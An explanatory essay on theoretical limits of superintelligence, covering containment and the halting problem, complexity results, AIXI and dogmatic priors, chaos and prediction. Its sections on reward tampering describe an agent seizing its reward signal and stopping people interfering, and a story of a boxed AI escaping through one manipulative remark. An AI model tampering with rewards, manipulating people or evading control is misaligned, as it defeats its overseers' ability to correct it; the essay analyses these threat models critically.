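In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied these ideas to superintelligence by considering a checker that could decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm people. Adding a harmful instruction to the end of any harmless program produces a new program that does harm if and only if the original finishes. A perfect harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that nobody could be certain of containing a superintelligence, because a machine able to run any program could run one that no checker had shown to be safe or harmful.

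The proof is correct, but it has little to do with intelligence. The program in it can be simple and only a few lines long, so the result applies to ordinary software as much as to superintelligence, and people manage to check a great deal of ordinary software. They don't need a checker that gives the right answer for every program, because they can use one that sometimes returns "don't know" and run only the programs it approves. They can also write programs that are easy to check.

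Real computers also have finite memories. If nothing outside interrupts it, such a machine must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. In principle, someone could therefore solve the halting problem for any real computer by waiting to see which happens. This doesn't help in practice, because a memory of only 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

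This argument *weakens* on the test for arguments about risk. It never depended on a maximally capable agent, but to show that people could not check a particular AI, it must also assume that the AI is one of the programs their methods cannot settle. That assumption is plausible for the AI that people build today. Computational Complexity observes that people generally knew how well-designed programs were supposed to work, but they do not understand how neural networks compute what they do and can mostly only watch their inputs and outputs. This results from how engineers currently build AI, and they might change it.

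### Problems that take too long

A computer may be able to solve a problem in principle and still take far too long. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow imagines that a Meta employee has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, because it contains only 44,850 pairs of people. But if Facebook has three billion users, the number of possible groups has more than 2,200 digits, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all.

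Computer scientists call a method efficient if it takes *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The P versus NP problem asks whether the two classes are the same. Finding groups of friends of any given size is one of tens of thousands of "NP-complete" problems, and an efficient method for any one of them would give efficient methods for all of them.

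Whether P equals NP was still an open question on December 3, 2026. Fortnow believes that P and NP are different but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", because it would have to rule out every possible efficient algorithm, including every possible neural network. A reader commented that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematics in a few months, and that someone could once have made Fortnow's argument about the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which mathematicians eventually proved even though they had to rule out every possible arrangement. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson is more hopeful. After a week of AI results in the field, he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that for the first time he felt a proof that P ≠ NP was "not far".

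Even knowing whether P equals NP might not reveal much about what AI could do in practice. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP and the efficient algorithm could still be too slow to use. Or P and NP could be different while existing software did well on the problems that people care about. Programs can already solve, or nearly solve, many practical cases of NP-complete problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities. So anyone who argues that no AI could do a task because the task is NP-complete is relying on an unproved conjecture and assuming that the cases that matter are among the hardest.

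### Which limits survived 2026?

Unlike a proved limit, which applies to every possible agent, a conjectured limit might only reflect what people have failed to discover so far, and the evidence for some of these conjectures was thin. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a note, then about two years old, on why researchers believed several of them. One concerned finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. A known method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and most researchers thought that nobody could do substantially better. They believed this mainly because many people had tried and failed, which, in the note's words, is "not mathematical evidence".

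Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced a more influential conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^*n* steps. The hypothesis is that, for some fixed number *c* greater than 0, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps.

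The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm, found by AI, that for every such *c* runs in less than 2^(*cn*) time once *n* is large enough. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal model found the core of its algorithm without human input, after writing 14 million tokens (fragments of text). The exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows roughly as *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Researchers had proved that many problems take at least a certain time if the hypothesis is true, and those results no longer establish any minimum time. There was a simpler refutation by late November, as Cook reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

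But OpenAI's algorithm makes no difference to problems small enough for a physical computer to handle. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to trying every combination unless the number of variables and clauses reaches 2^131071. The observable universe contains fewer than 2^270 atoms. The algorithm removed a limit only on the unbounded reading, where problems can be as large as we like.

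AI has also proved new limits. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI proved the conjecture VP ≠ VNP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes it as a long-recognized "warmup" for P versus NP. The conjecture concerns the *permanent*, a number calculated from a square table of numbers by adding and multiplying. The companies showed that, as the table grows, this calculation requires more steps than any polynomial allows. The best known method takes about 2^*n* steps for a table with *n* rows, which is far more than the proved minimum, so a faster method may still exist.

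There is no such gap for multiplying two such tables, or matrices. The ordinary method takes about *n*³ steps, and some experts were confident that the best possible exponent was 2. As Aaronson reported, OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. Doubling the size of very large matrices therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 with the best methods, compared with 8 for the ordinary one, and no superintelligence will find a method with a lower exponent.

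Two results on *linear programming* show how easily one can mistake a limit on a method for a limit on a task. Linear programming means finding the best plan when the goal and all the constraints are linear, such as finding the cheapest mix of animal feeds that supplies enough of each nutrient. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI settled the field's two big open problems in the same week. One solution is a *strongly polynomial* algorithm, an efficient method whose number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints, not on how many digits the numbers have.

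The other result is about the many-dimensional, flat-faced solids defined by the constraints of linear programs. The best plan, if there is one, can usually be found at a corner of the solid, and the popular simplex method moves from corner to corner along the edges. Hirsch asked early on whether a solid with *n* faces in *d* dimensions always has a path of at most *n* − *d* edges between any two corners. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a solid with two corners whose shortest path is about 5 percent longer than that. Researchers then asked whether some polynomial in *n* and *d* would always be enough, and OpenAI's AI showed that none is. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, counts such results among major advances that AI has made in all areas of mathematics. So from some starting corners, any route along the edges can be extremely long, but the new algorithm solves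 the same linear programs efficiently by other means.

Cryptography relies heavily on conjectured limits. Many of the codes that protect bank transfers and private messages are safe only if certain problems are hard, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and it could be easy even if P ≠ NP. In late November, Aaronson was virtually certain, on the word of several people he trusted, that AI companies had made major discoveries in this area, though he was much less sure what they were. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had told the US government about weaknesses their AI had found, that these posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings.

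The security of at least one encryption method does not depend on any conjecture. To use a *one-time pad*, the sender combines a message with a random key of the same length, and never uses that key again. Anyone who intercepts the result learns only the length of the message, because for every possible message of that length there is a key that would have produced the same result. Even a maximally capable AI could not work out the message from the intercepted text alone. It would have to steal the key or see the unencrypted message.

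## AIXI, a mathematical definition of the most intelligent agent

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, the agent with the highest average score over every environment that a computer could simulate. It is the best attempt so far to define maximal intelligence precisely. No computer could run AIXI, but mathematicians have proved results about it, some of which make it hard to call AIXI the most intelligent agent without qualification.

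### Actions, observations and rewards

The definition rests on the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. Legg and Hutter (2007) formalize this idea in *Universal Intelligence* by having an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's only goal is to collect reward, but an environment can reward winning at chess, solving a puzzle or almost anything else. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two coins and earns a dollar for each correct guess. It should always guess one head if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

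Comparing agents also requires deciding how much the future matters. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every round. Another spends 80 rounds experimenting, earning an average of 0.2 a round, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cut-off by admitting only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, however many rounds there are. How much it matters to be quick then depends on the environment.

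### The Legg-Hutter score

There are infinitely many environments, so an average cannot count them all equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight. They measure complexity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K*, because a short program can print it in a loop. Most random strings of that length cannot be produced by a program much shorter than the string itself.

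An environment with complexity *K* gets a weight of 2^(−*K*), so each extra bit halves the weight. This is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same first four numbers and then 58.

The Legg-Hutter score of an agent is

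Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, described by a rule that gives the probability of each action after any possible history.
- μ is an environment, and Σ means adding up the results for every computable environment whose total reward cannot exceed 1.
- *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that π would earn in μ on average.
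- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score, which lies between 0 and 1.

A specialist scores badly on this measure. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score below a program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, because the table helps in many simple environments and Deep Blue can only play chess. Planning raises the score further. Legg and Hutter imagine a playground slide where an agent gets a small reward for each turn it rests at the bottom. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down on the next turn gives more than five times as much as resting for both turns. An agent that looks only one turn ahead misses this larger reward because it never chooses to climb.

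### How AIXI chooses, and what it maximizes

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. It begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by 2^(−*K*). After each observation and reward, it does a Bayesian update, multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to what just happened and then rescaling the weights. It considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

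A toy example with three environments shows how this works. In each, the agent twice chooses between pressing button A and button B, and each press gives a reward of 1/2 or 0.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-world | 1 bit | 1/2 | A always pays and B never does |
| B-world | 2 bits | 1/4 | B always pays and A never does |
| Trap | 4 bits | 1/16 | B pays, but pressing A pays nothing and stops all later rewards |

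The best agent presses A first. If A gives a reward, the agent must be in A-world, so it presses A again and earns 1 in total. If A gives no reward, the agent rules out A-world. The weights of B-world and Trap, 1/4 and 1/16, become probabilities of 4/5 and 1/5, and the agent switches to B. It earns 1/2 in B-world and nothing in Trap. Its score is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/16 × 0 = 0.625. An agent that presses B first, and switches only if B gives no reward, earns 1/2 in A-world and 1 in each of the others, for a score of 0.5625.

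But in Trap the best agent earns nothing, while an agent that always presses B earns the maximum reward. AIXI maximizes only the weighted average. Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment, but no other agent can expect more under the same weights. No agent could be best everywhere, because any first action is punished for ever in some environment and rewarded for ever in another.

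Legg and Hutter give a grimmer example. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" He hands over the note whenever the answer is yes, but he has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. Any intelligent player will have learned to say yes by then, while a player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. So even AIXI could lose a particular contest to a person or any other opponent.

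### There is no most intelligent machine

No program can calculate *K* in general, because finding the shortest program for a result means ruling out shorter ones that may never stop, and no program can always tell whether another will stop (the halting problem). AIXI is also incomputable.

Computable agents can still get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this using an agent with a table of what AIXI would do, covering enough rounds that the remaining rewards hardly count. But no computable agent reaches the maximum, so for every machine there is another with a higher score. On this measure, only an agent that is not a machine has maximal capability.

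The proof does not help anyone build such an agent, because there is no general method for filling in the table. Calculating the score is also a problem, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, looked for an approximation that could serve as a practical test. Other programs approximate AIXI itself and improve with more computing power, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains in intelligence.

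### The choice of programming language

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or strictly speaking on the *reference machine* that runs the programs. This dependence is usually harmless, because a translator of fixed length can turn programs for one machine into programs for another, so switching machines changes *K* by at most a constant. For a system that only makes predictions, the switch adds at most a fixed number of mistakes.

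An agent is more vulnerable to the choice of language, because its beliefs affect what it tries and therefore what it learns. If another language describes Trap in one bit, A-world in two and B-world in four, the best agent in the toy case now presses B first. Each language has its own most intelligent agent, which is not the best by the other language's weights.

Leike and Hutter show that the problem can be much worse. They design one reference machine for an agent that lives for a fixed number of rounds. Every program for this machine begins with a key that scrambles the agent's actions, as a one-time pad scrambles a message. Averaged over all the keys, the agent's actions make no difference to what happens. Every agent, including one that does nothing, therefore gets the same score, which is the maximum.

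They also construct a *dogmatic prior*, which can make AIXI follow almost any rule. (A prior is the set of weights an agent starts with.) Take a computable rule, such as "always do nothing", and a small number, such as 0.01. The prior gives a weight of 1/2 to an environment that seems normal while the agent follows the rule, but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. The usual mixture of all environments gets a weight of only 0.005. Both predict exactly the same observations for an obedient agent, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 however long it obeys. The agent expects a reward of less than 0.01 from breaking the rule, and will follow it for as long as it expects more than that from obeying. It therefore never learns that breaking the rule would not have ended its rewards. Such an AIXI could keep predicting only one in three binary digits correctly, while tossing a coin would get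 half right.

The difference between the machines that causes this is surprisingly small. With these numbers, the bad machine needs only about seven extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary one. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when measured with another, and any computable agent can score close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it.

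Nobody knows which machine is the natural choice. A 2010 attempt to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another produced no stable answer. Requiring a machine to have a short description in some standard language raises the same problem for the choice of language. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor itself, but supports measuring intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments.

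Comparing agents without weights does not identify a best one either. An agent is *Pareto optimal* if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever the reference machine, but Leike and Hutter proved that every other agent is too. For any agent and a rival that behaves differently, some computable environment leads both to the first point where they differ, then rewards the agent's choice for ever and punishes the rival's. The rival does worse in that environment, so it does not do at least as well in every one. The same difficulty arose in comparing a being that can boil the sea with one that can light a lamp. Ranking agents therefore requires weights, and the ranking depends on which weights one picks.

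A more promising remedy is to make the agent explore more than would be best according to its beliefs. One such agent, BayesExp, eventually does almost as well as possible on average over time, in any computable environment and on any reference machine. But it has to take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet that standard of performance by falling into a trap it can never escape, since every action there is equally good.

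Genewein and colleagues suggest training real systems on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This could correct a dogmatic belief if the data included what happened to others who broke the rule. An agent that learned only from its own experience would never find out, because it would never break the rule itself.

### An agent outside its own world

AIXI is incomputable but considers only computable environments, so it cannot consider the possibility that the world contains AIXI or another agent like it. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call agents like AIXI "dualistic" because they exist outside their environments and interact with them only in fixed ways.

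This means that two AIXIs interacting with each other have no guarantee that their predictions will become accurate. Bayesian predictions are sure to become accurate if the agent gave some weight to the truth at the start, a condition known as having a *grain of truth*, but each AIXI gives no weight to the truth about the other. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* why adding the missing hypothesis is not enough. If one agent adds the other's strategy to its hypotheses, its own best strategy may change. The other agent must then add this new strategy to its hypotheses, which may change its own best strategy, and so on.

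In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and colleagues showed how to avoid this loop with *reflective oracles*. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program consults the same oracle. Suppose a program asks whether it is more likely than not to turn on a lamp, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle can avoid a contradiction by answering "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability. The lamp then comes on with probability exactly one half, a borderline case in which the oracle may give either answer. In 2016 Jan Leike and colleagues used these oracles to define a version of AIXI that can consider environments containing other agents of the same kind.

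These agents still treat themselves as separate from the world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied an agent that uses one model to predict both its observations and its own actions. With the standard set of hypotheses, the agent had no hypothesis that described its own behaviour, and it failed to learn from some sequences designed to defeat it.

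Meulemans and colleagues combine the single model with an oracle, so that each hypothesis describes a whole universe with the agent inside it. Such an agent can treat its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself can reason that the copy will make the same choice, and so decide to cooperate.

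The new agents are also incomputable, and they can predict one another only if they all use the same oracle, so some of their agreement is built in from the start. Dogmatic beliefs can become even harder to unlearn, because the agent may treat its own breaking of a rule as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues also leave open how an agent could safely change its own program or goals. For several agents, they prove that each ends up doing nearly the best it can given its own beliefs about the rest, which is a kind of equilibrium and does not identify one agent as the most intelligent.

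### What AIXI reveals about real systems

Genewein and colleagues think that studying AIXI can still help us understand the AI that people build. Forecasts based on today's systems may go wrong if superintelligence turns out to be very different from them. Reasoning from AIXI starts instead from a theoretical limit. No other method of prediction makes fewer mistakes on average under the same weights, so AIXI limits how efficiently anything can learn.

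Genewein and colleagues also see a connection with how companies train language models. These models learn to predict text, and good prediction is closely related to finding short descriptions of the data. Training a huge model on a large part of the internet might therefore roughly approximate, with limited resources, what AIXI does when it weighs every program. Some recent theory suggests that AIXI's predictor could do most of what AIXI does, and developers could then add planning. Genewein and colleagues call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and they accept that modern AI has not mainly come from this theory. They add that a specialized system may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, and that AIXI is sure to win only when the range of tasks becomes broad enough.

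As with any arbitrarily capable machine, we can infer the limits of real systems from AIXI more safely than we can infer their behaviour. AIXI has no tendencies left over from training, for example, and like Norton's infinite cylinder, it may differ from every member of the series it is supposed to complete. Anyone who predicts that real systems will do something because AIXI would do it needs a further argument.

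### Would an advanced agent seize control of its reward?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, make a prediction of this sort about an idealized agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. Suppose people send the agent a large reward whenever they are pleased with the state of the world. The agent might conclude that its goal is to bring about what pleases people, or to make the reward signal arrive, because its past experience fits both hypotheses equally well.

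The agent could test them. For example, if a camera reads the reward from a number on a screen, the agent could hold up a card with a higher number to the camera. If its reward went up, it would have a reason to take over the signal and stop anyone from interfering. Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* states that, under six assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent with long-term plans "would cause everyone to die". The assumptions are roughly as follows.

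| Assumption | Does it need an ideal agent? |
|---|---|
| The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its world | No, human level is enough |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them | Only approximately |
| It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the signal | No, this depends on its design and training |
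| Testing the two hypotheses is cheap | No, this depends on its situation |
| If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | No, but this comes close to assuming unlimited power |
| A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less than optimal one if winning is possible | No, but it must be far enough ahead of its opponents |

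The theory of ideal agents does not support the assumption about bias. With a suitable dogmatic prior, even AIXI would never tamper with its reward signal, so it would never learn whether tampering increased its reward. Whether a real system has such a bias depends on how people build it.

It may also be possible to remove the incentive. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) ask whether people could get even arbitrarily capable agents to do what people want. One of their proposals is an agent that judges each plan by the agent's current reward function. The agent would then see no advantage in replacing that function with one that gives higher rewards, because it wouldn't use the new function to make the decision.

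Others doubt that training with rewards produces a system that wants rewards at all. Cohen discusses this objection in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A monk, for example, may believe that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it. Cohen and colleagues also examine several ways to avoid the problem, such as making agents care only about the near future or having them imitate people, but they have concerns about all of these approaches.

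The step from tampering to catastrophe depends on the last two assumptions. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* compares fighting such an agent with playing Go against AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players. But in Go both sides have the same kinds of moves and can see the whole board. People who run an AI can limit its actions, watch it and turn it off, though how much that helps depends on how much more capable it is than they are.

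This argument *weakens* under the test for arguments about risk. It never needed a maximally capable agent, and its conclusion about tampering requires only roughly human ability, in a system that actually pursues reward and has no bias against the idea. The conclusion that everyone would die also requires the agent to plan far ahead and to have enough skill and available actions to overcome the people trying to stop it. The mathematics of ideal agents does not supply this further premise, which is about a particular AI and its surroundings.

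## Predicting pinball, weather and people

To plan far ahead, an agent has to predict the results of its actions, and some stories about superintelligence assume that it could do so almost without limit. AI Impacts had heard one such story but never found it in writing, and retells it in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). People keep an AI in a box and talk to it. It makes a remark that slightly changes somebody's tone of voice in their next conversation. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with tiny factories that kill everyone. A related claim is that a superintelligence could work out the laws of physics from almost no data.

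### The falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the claim about physics in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern, and people decode it as pictures of a universe with different physics. The pictures arrive ten years apart, so people have plenty of time to study each one, and they eventually outwit the slow-thinking aliens who sent them. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He argues that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

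Yudkowsky accepts that the amount of data limits what anyone can learn from it. On average, one more bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. This limit is high, since twenty bits are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million, and a webcam frame contains far more than that.

But most of those bits have nothing to do with gravity. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, titotal, a computational physicist, compares them to photographs taken in a dark room with the lens cap on, where a better camera hardly helps. titotal argues that a few frames might reveal that the apple is a solid object falling at a constant acceleration. After that, each new frame adds less and less.

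The frames do not show that masses attract each other. Two apples falling side by side speed up at the same rate and do not visibly move toward each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, they attract each other with a force of about three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. To explain the fall by attraction, the AI would have to suppose that something off screen is about 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple. It could more simply suppose that the ground pulls equally on everything, or that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship.

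Physicists chose between such theories by experiment and observation. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a ball weighing about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance, and a casing to keep out draughts. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from long observation of Mercury's orbit and from photographs of a solar eclipse. titotal also tricked readers by inviting them to deduce general relativity from two pictures, one of an apple and one of grass. Both turned out to be computer graphics, produced by software that contained neither theory of gravity.

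Yudkowsky's sentence is true if it means only that general relativity would be somewhere on the list. An ideal reasoner such as AIXI starts with every computable hypothesis, so general relativity would be on its list before it saw an apple. The spaceship theory is even close to Einstein's starting point, that nobody in a closed cabin can tell steady acceleration from gravity. But a theory on a list is not much use until some evidence favours it over its rivals, and three frames of an apple do not provide any. titotal expects that an AI with the same experimental results could have found the laws of physics much faster than people did. Real AI systems can read those results in textbooks, so a lack of data would hold them back mainly where nobody has yet done the experiment.

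### Twelve bounces

Some predictions fail even when the laws are known and simple. A system is *chaotic* if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. In *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers three round disks at the top of a pinball table. Each has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gap *L* between any two is 5 centimetres. The ball rolls without friction, and the player wants it to bounce between the disks for as long as possible.

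Suppose we don't know exactly where the ball is, and it could be on either of two parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart.

1. The two paths meet the first disk at slightly different points. Because the disk is round, its surface faces in slightly different directions there. For a ball coming in almost head-on, the difference is an angle of *d*/*R*, measured in radians.
2. A ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrives, so the bounce doubles the difference. The two paths now point 2*d*/*R* apart.
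3. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the paths are at least *L* × 2*d*/*R* apart, which is 5*d*.

The uncertainty therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce, and faster if the ball hits a disk off-centre. An initial uncertainty the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows by a factor of at least 5¹² after 12 bounces, to at least 2.4 centimetres. This is more than the radius of a disk, so one path could strike the middle of a disk that the other misses.

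Better equipment helps surprisingly little.

| Uncertainty at the start | Bounces until it exceeds the radius of a disk |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 4 |
| 0.001 millimetres | 7 |
| 0.000001 millimetres | 11 |
| 0.0000001 millimetres, about one atom | 12 |

The last player in the table is a million times as precise as the first and can predict eight more bounces. Each further bounce requires five times the precision, whoever is playing. Extra intelligence cannot replace that precision, because the calculation is already easy and the player lacks information about where the ball is. A superintelligence could help only by designing better cameras and launchers.

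Heninger treats the width of an atom as the limit, in principle, on how precisely the ball's position can be known. The reason given is the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics, by which fixing the position more exactly makes the velocity less certain. But a pinball is heavy enough that the principle allows much finer precision, about 10⁻¹⁷ metres if the ball weighs 80 grams and moves at a metre per second. Even that would extend the forecast only to about 22 bounces, and the player would need to know the shape and position of every disk just as exactly.

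### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

The weather is the best-known chaotic system. According to Heninger and Johnson, after about ten days, detailed simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place. As in pinball, halving the errors in the starting measurements extends the forecast by only a fixed amount of time, however small those errors already were.

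Meteorologists have traditionally put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks, but this may be too low. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of forecasts by GraphCast, an AI weather model, to best fit the weather that followed. The adjusted forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days. Nobody could make these adjustments in advance, because they require knowing the later weather, and some of them compensated for errors in GraphCast. Still, an AI with far better measurements might forecast the weather a month ahead. Forecasting a particular storm a year ahead would be far harder, because the required precision grows exponentially with the length of the forecast.

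### Steering instead of predicting

People cannot predict chaotic systems either, yet they have flown to the Moon. So chaos does not by itself imply that a superintelligence would be little better than us. That conclusion would also require that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, which nobody has shown.

Heninger notes that professional pinball players get around the problem by catching the ball with the flippers, then aiming it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They mostly keep the ball away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. AI Impacts adds that an AI could also beat people by reacting faster.

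Another method is to keep correcting the system. A player who could measure the ball after every bounce and nudge it back to within 0.1 millimetres of its course could keep it bouncing indefinitely. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next disk, and the next nudge would reduce it again. The player would never need to predict more than one bounce ahead. Engineers can likewise keep a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos, upright by rapidly vibrating its support. Cloud seeding gives people a little control over the weather, though AI Impacts points out that anyone trying to steer it would have to adjust their methods daily.

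A planner can also rely on averages. We do not know whether it will rain in London on a particular day next year, but we can estimate how many wet days there will be. In some chaotic systems, however, averages also change unpredictably. Even so, Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed.

A planner that relies on correcting its plan must stay in contact with whatever it is steering, and it loses control if somebody breaks that contact. An AI that could foresee everything might need only one remark to escape from its box, whereas an AI that has to correct its plan needs continued access to the world outside.

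### Simulating a person

The story of the remark also depends on predicting people. AI Impacts reports that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and that uncertainty about their state typically grows large in less than a second. If this affects what people do, even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop behaving like the original. In that case, an AI could not test thousands of sentences on a simulated person and choose one that was certain to work on the real person.

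It is unclear how much of human behaviour is unpredictable in this way. Researchers can rarely tell chaos from noise in recordings of a whole brain. AI Impacts also accepts that much of what people do is easy to predict, and that we often predict it by imagining ourselves in their place. A swindler, for example, can deceive a victim without knowing which of the victim's neurons will fire. AI Impacts suggested using the most effective brainwashing that people have carried out on one another as a guide to how far manipulation can go, but had not studied this itself.

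### Does intelligence help less with long-term plans?

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) apply the same reasoning to companies and governments in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, from long-term ones, such as making a company as valuable as possible over ten years. Other people can test a bridge design before it is built, but nobody can judge a ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has tried it. Events further in the future are harder to predict, and eventually even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Extra intelligence should therefore help an engineer more than a chief executive.

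Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people in many technical fields, but they think the contest that matters is between an AI with long-term goals and people helped by short-term AI. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. If superior intelligence adds little to long-term strategy, the first firm will not have a decisive advantage.

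Barak and Edelman's evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, economists about 1, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. Yet these chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast and accurate thinking were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about 3 standard deviations above the average.

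They also argue that long-term strategy is hard to train. Suppose an AI is rewarded only when a plan succeeds, and each step has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end. Fewer than one plan in a hundred will survive 500 steps, so the AI will rarely receive a reward to learn from. Developers can reduce this problem by rewarding progress along the way, but then somebody has to know what counts as progress.

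AI Impacts thinks that Barak and Edelman are partly right. In a chaotic system, each increase in intelligence may help less than the last, but finding the best rules of thumb can still be very difficult. The Swedish scores might only mean that chief executives also need other qualities, such as charm, and that few people have all of them. AI Impacts also objects that how chaotic a system is matters, not just how far ahead one looks. A reader of the original essay gave an example from mathematics: Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, and Grigori Perelman later completed it. This was a long-term plan, but later events could not make its finished steps untrue.

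The Swedish data also cover only the range of human ability, so they may be a poor guide to a machine far outside it. AI Impacts concludes that a superintelligence's advantage may be smaller than people expect, but that Barak and Edelman have not shown it to be close to zero. People do badly at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

### Can AI forecast events better than people?

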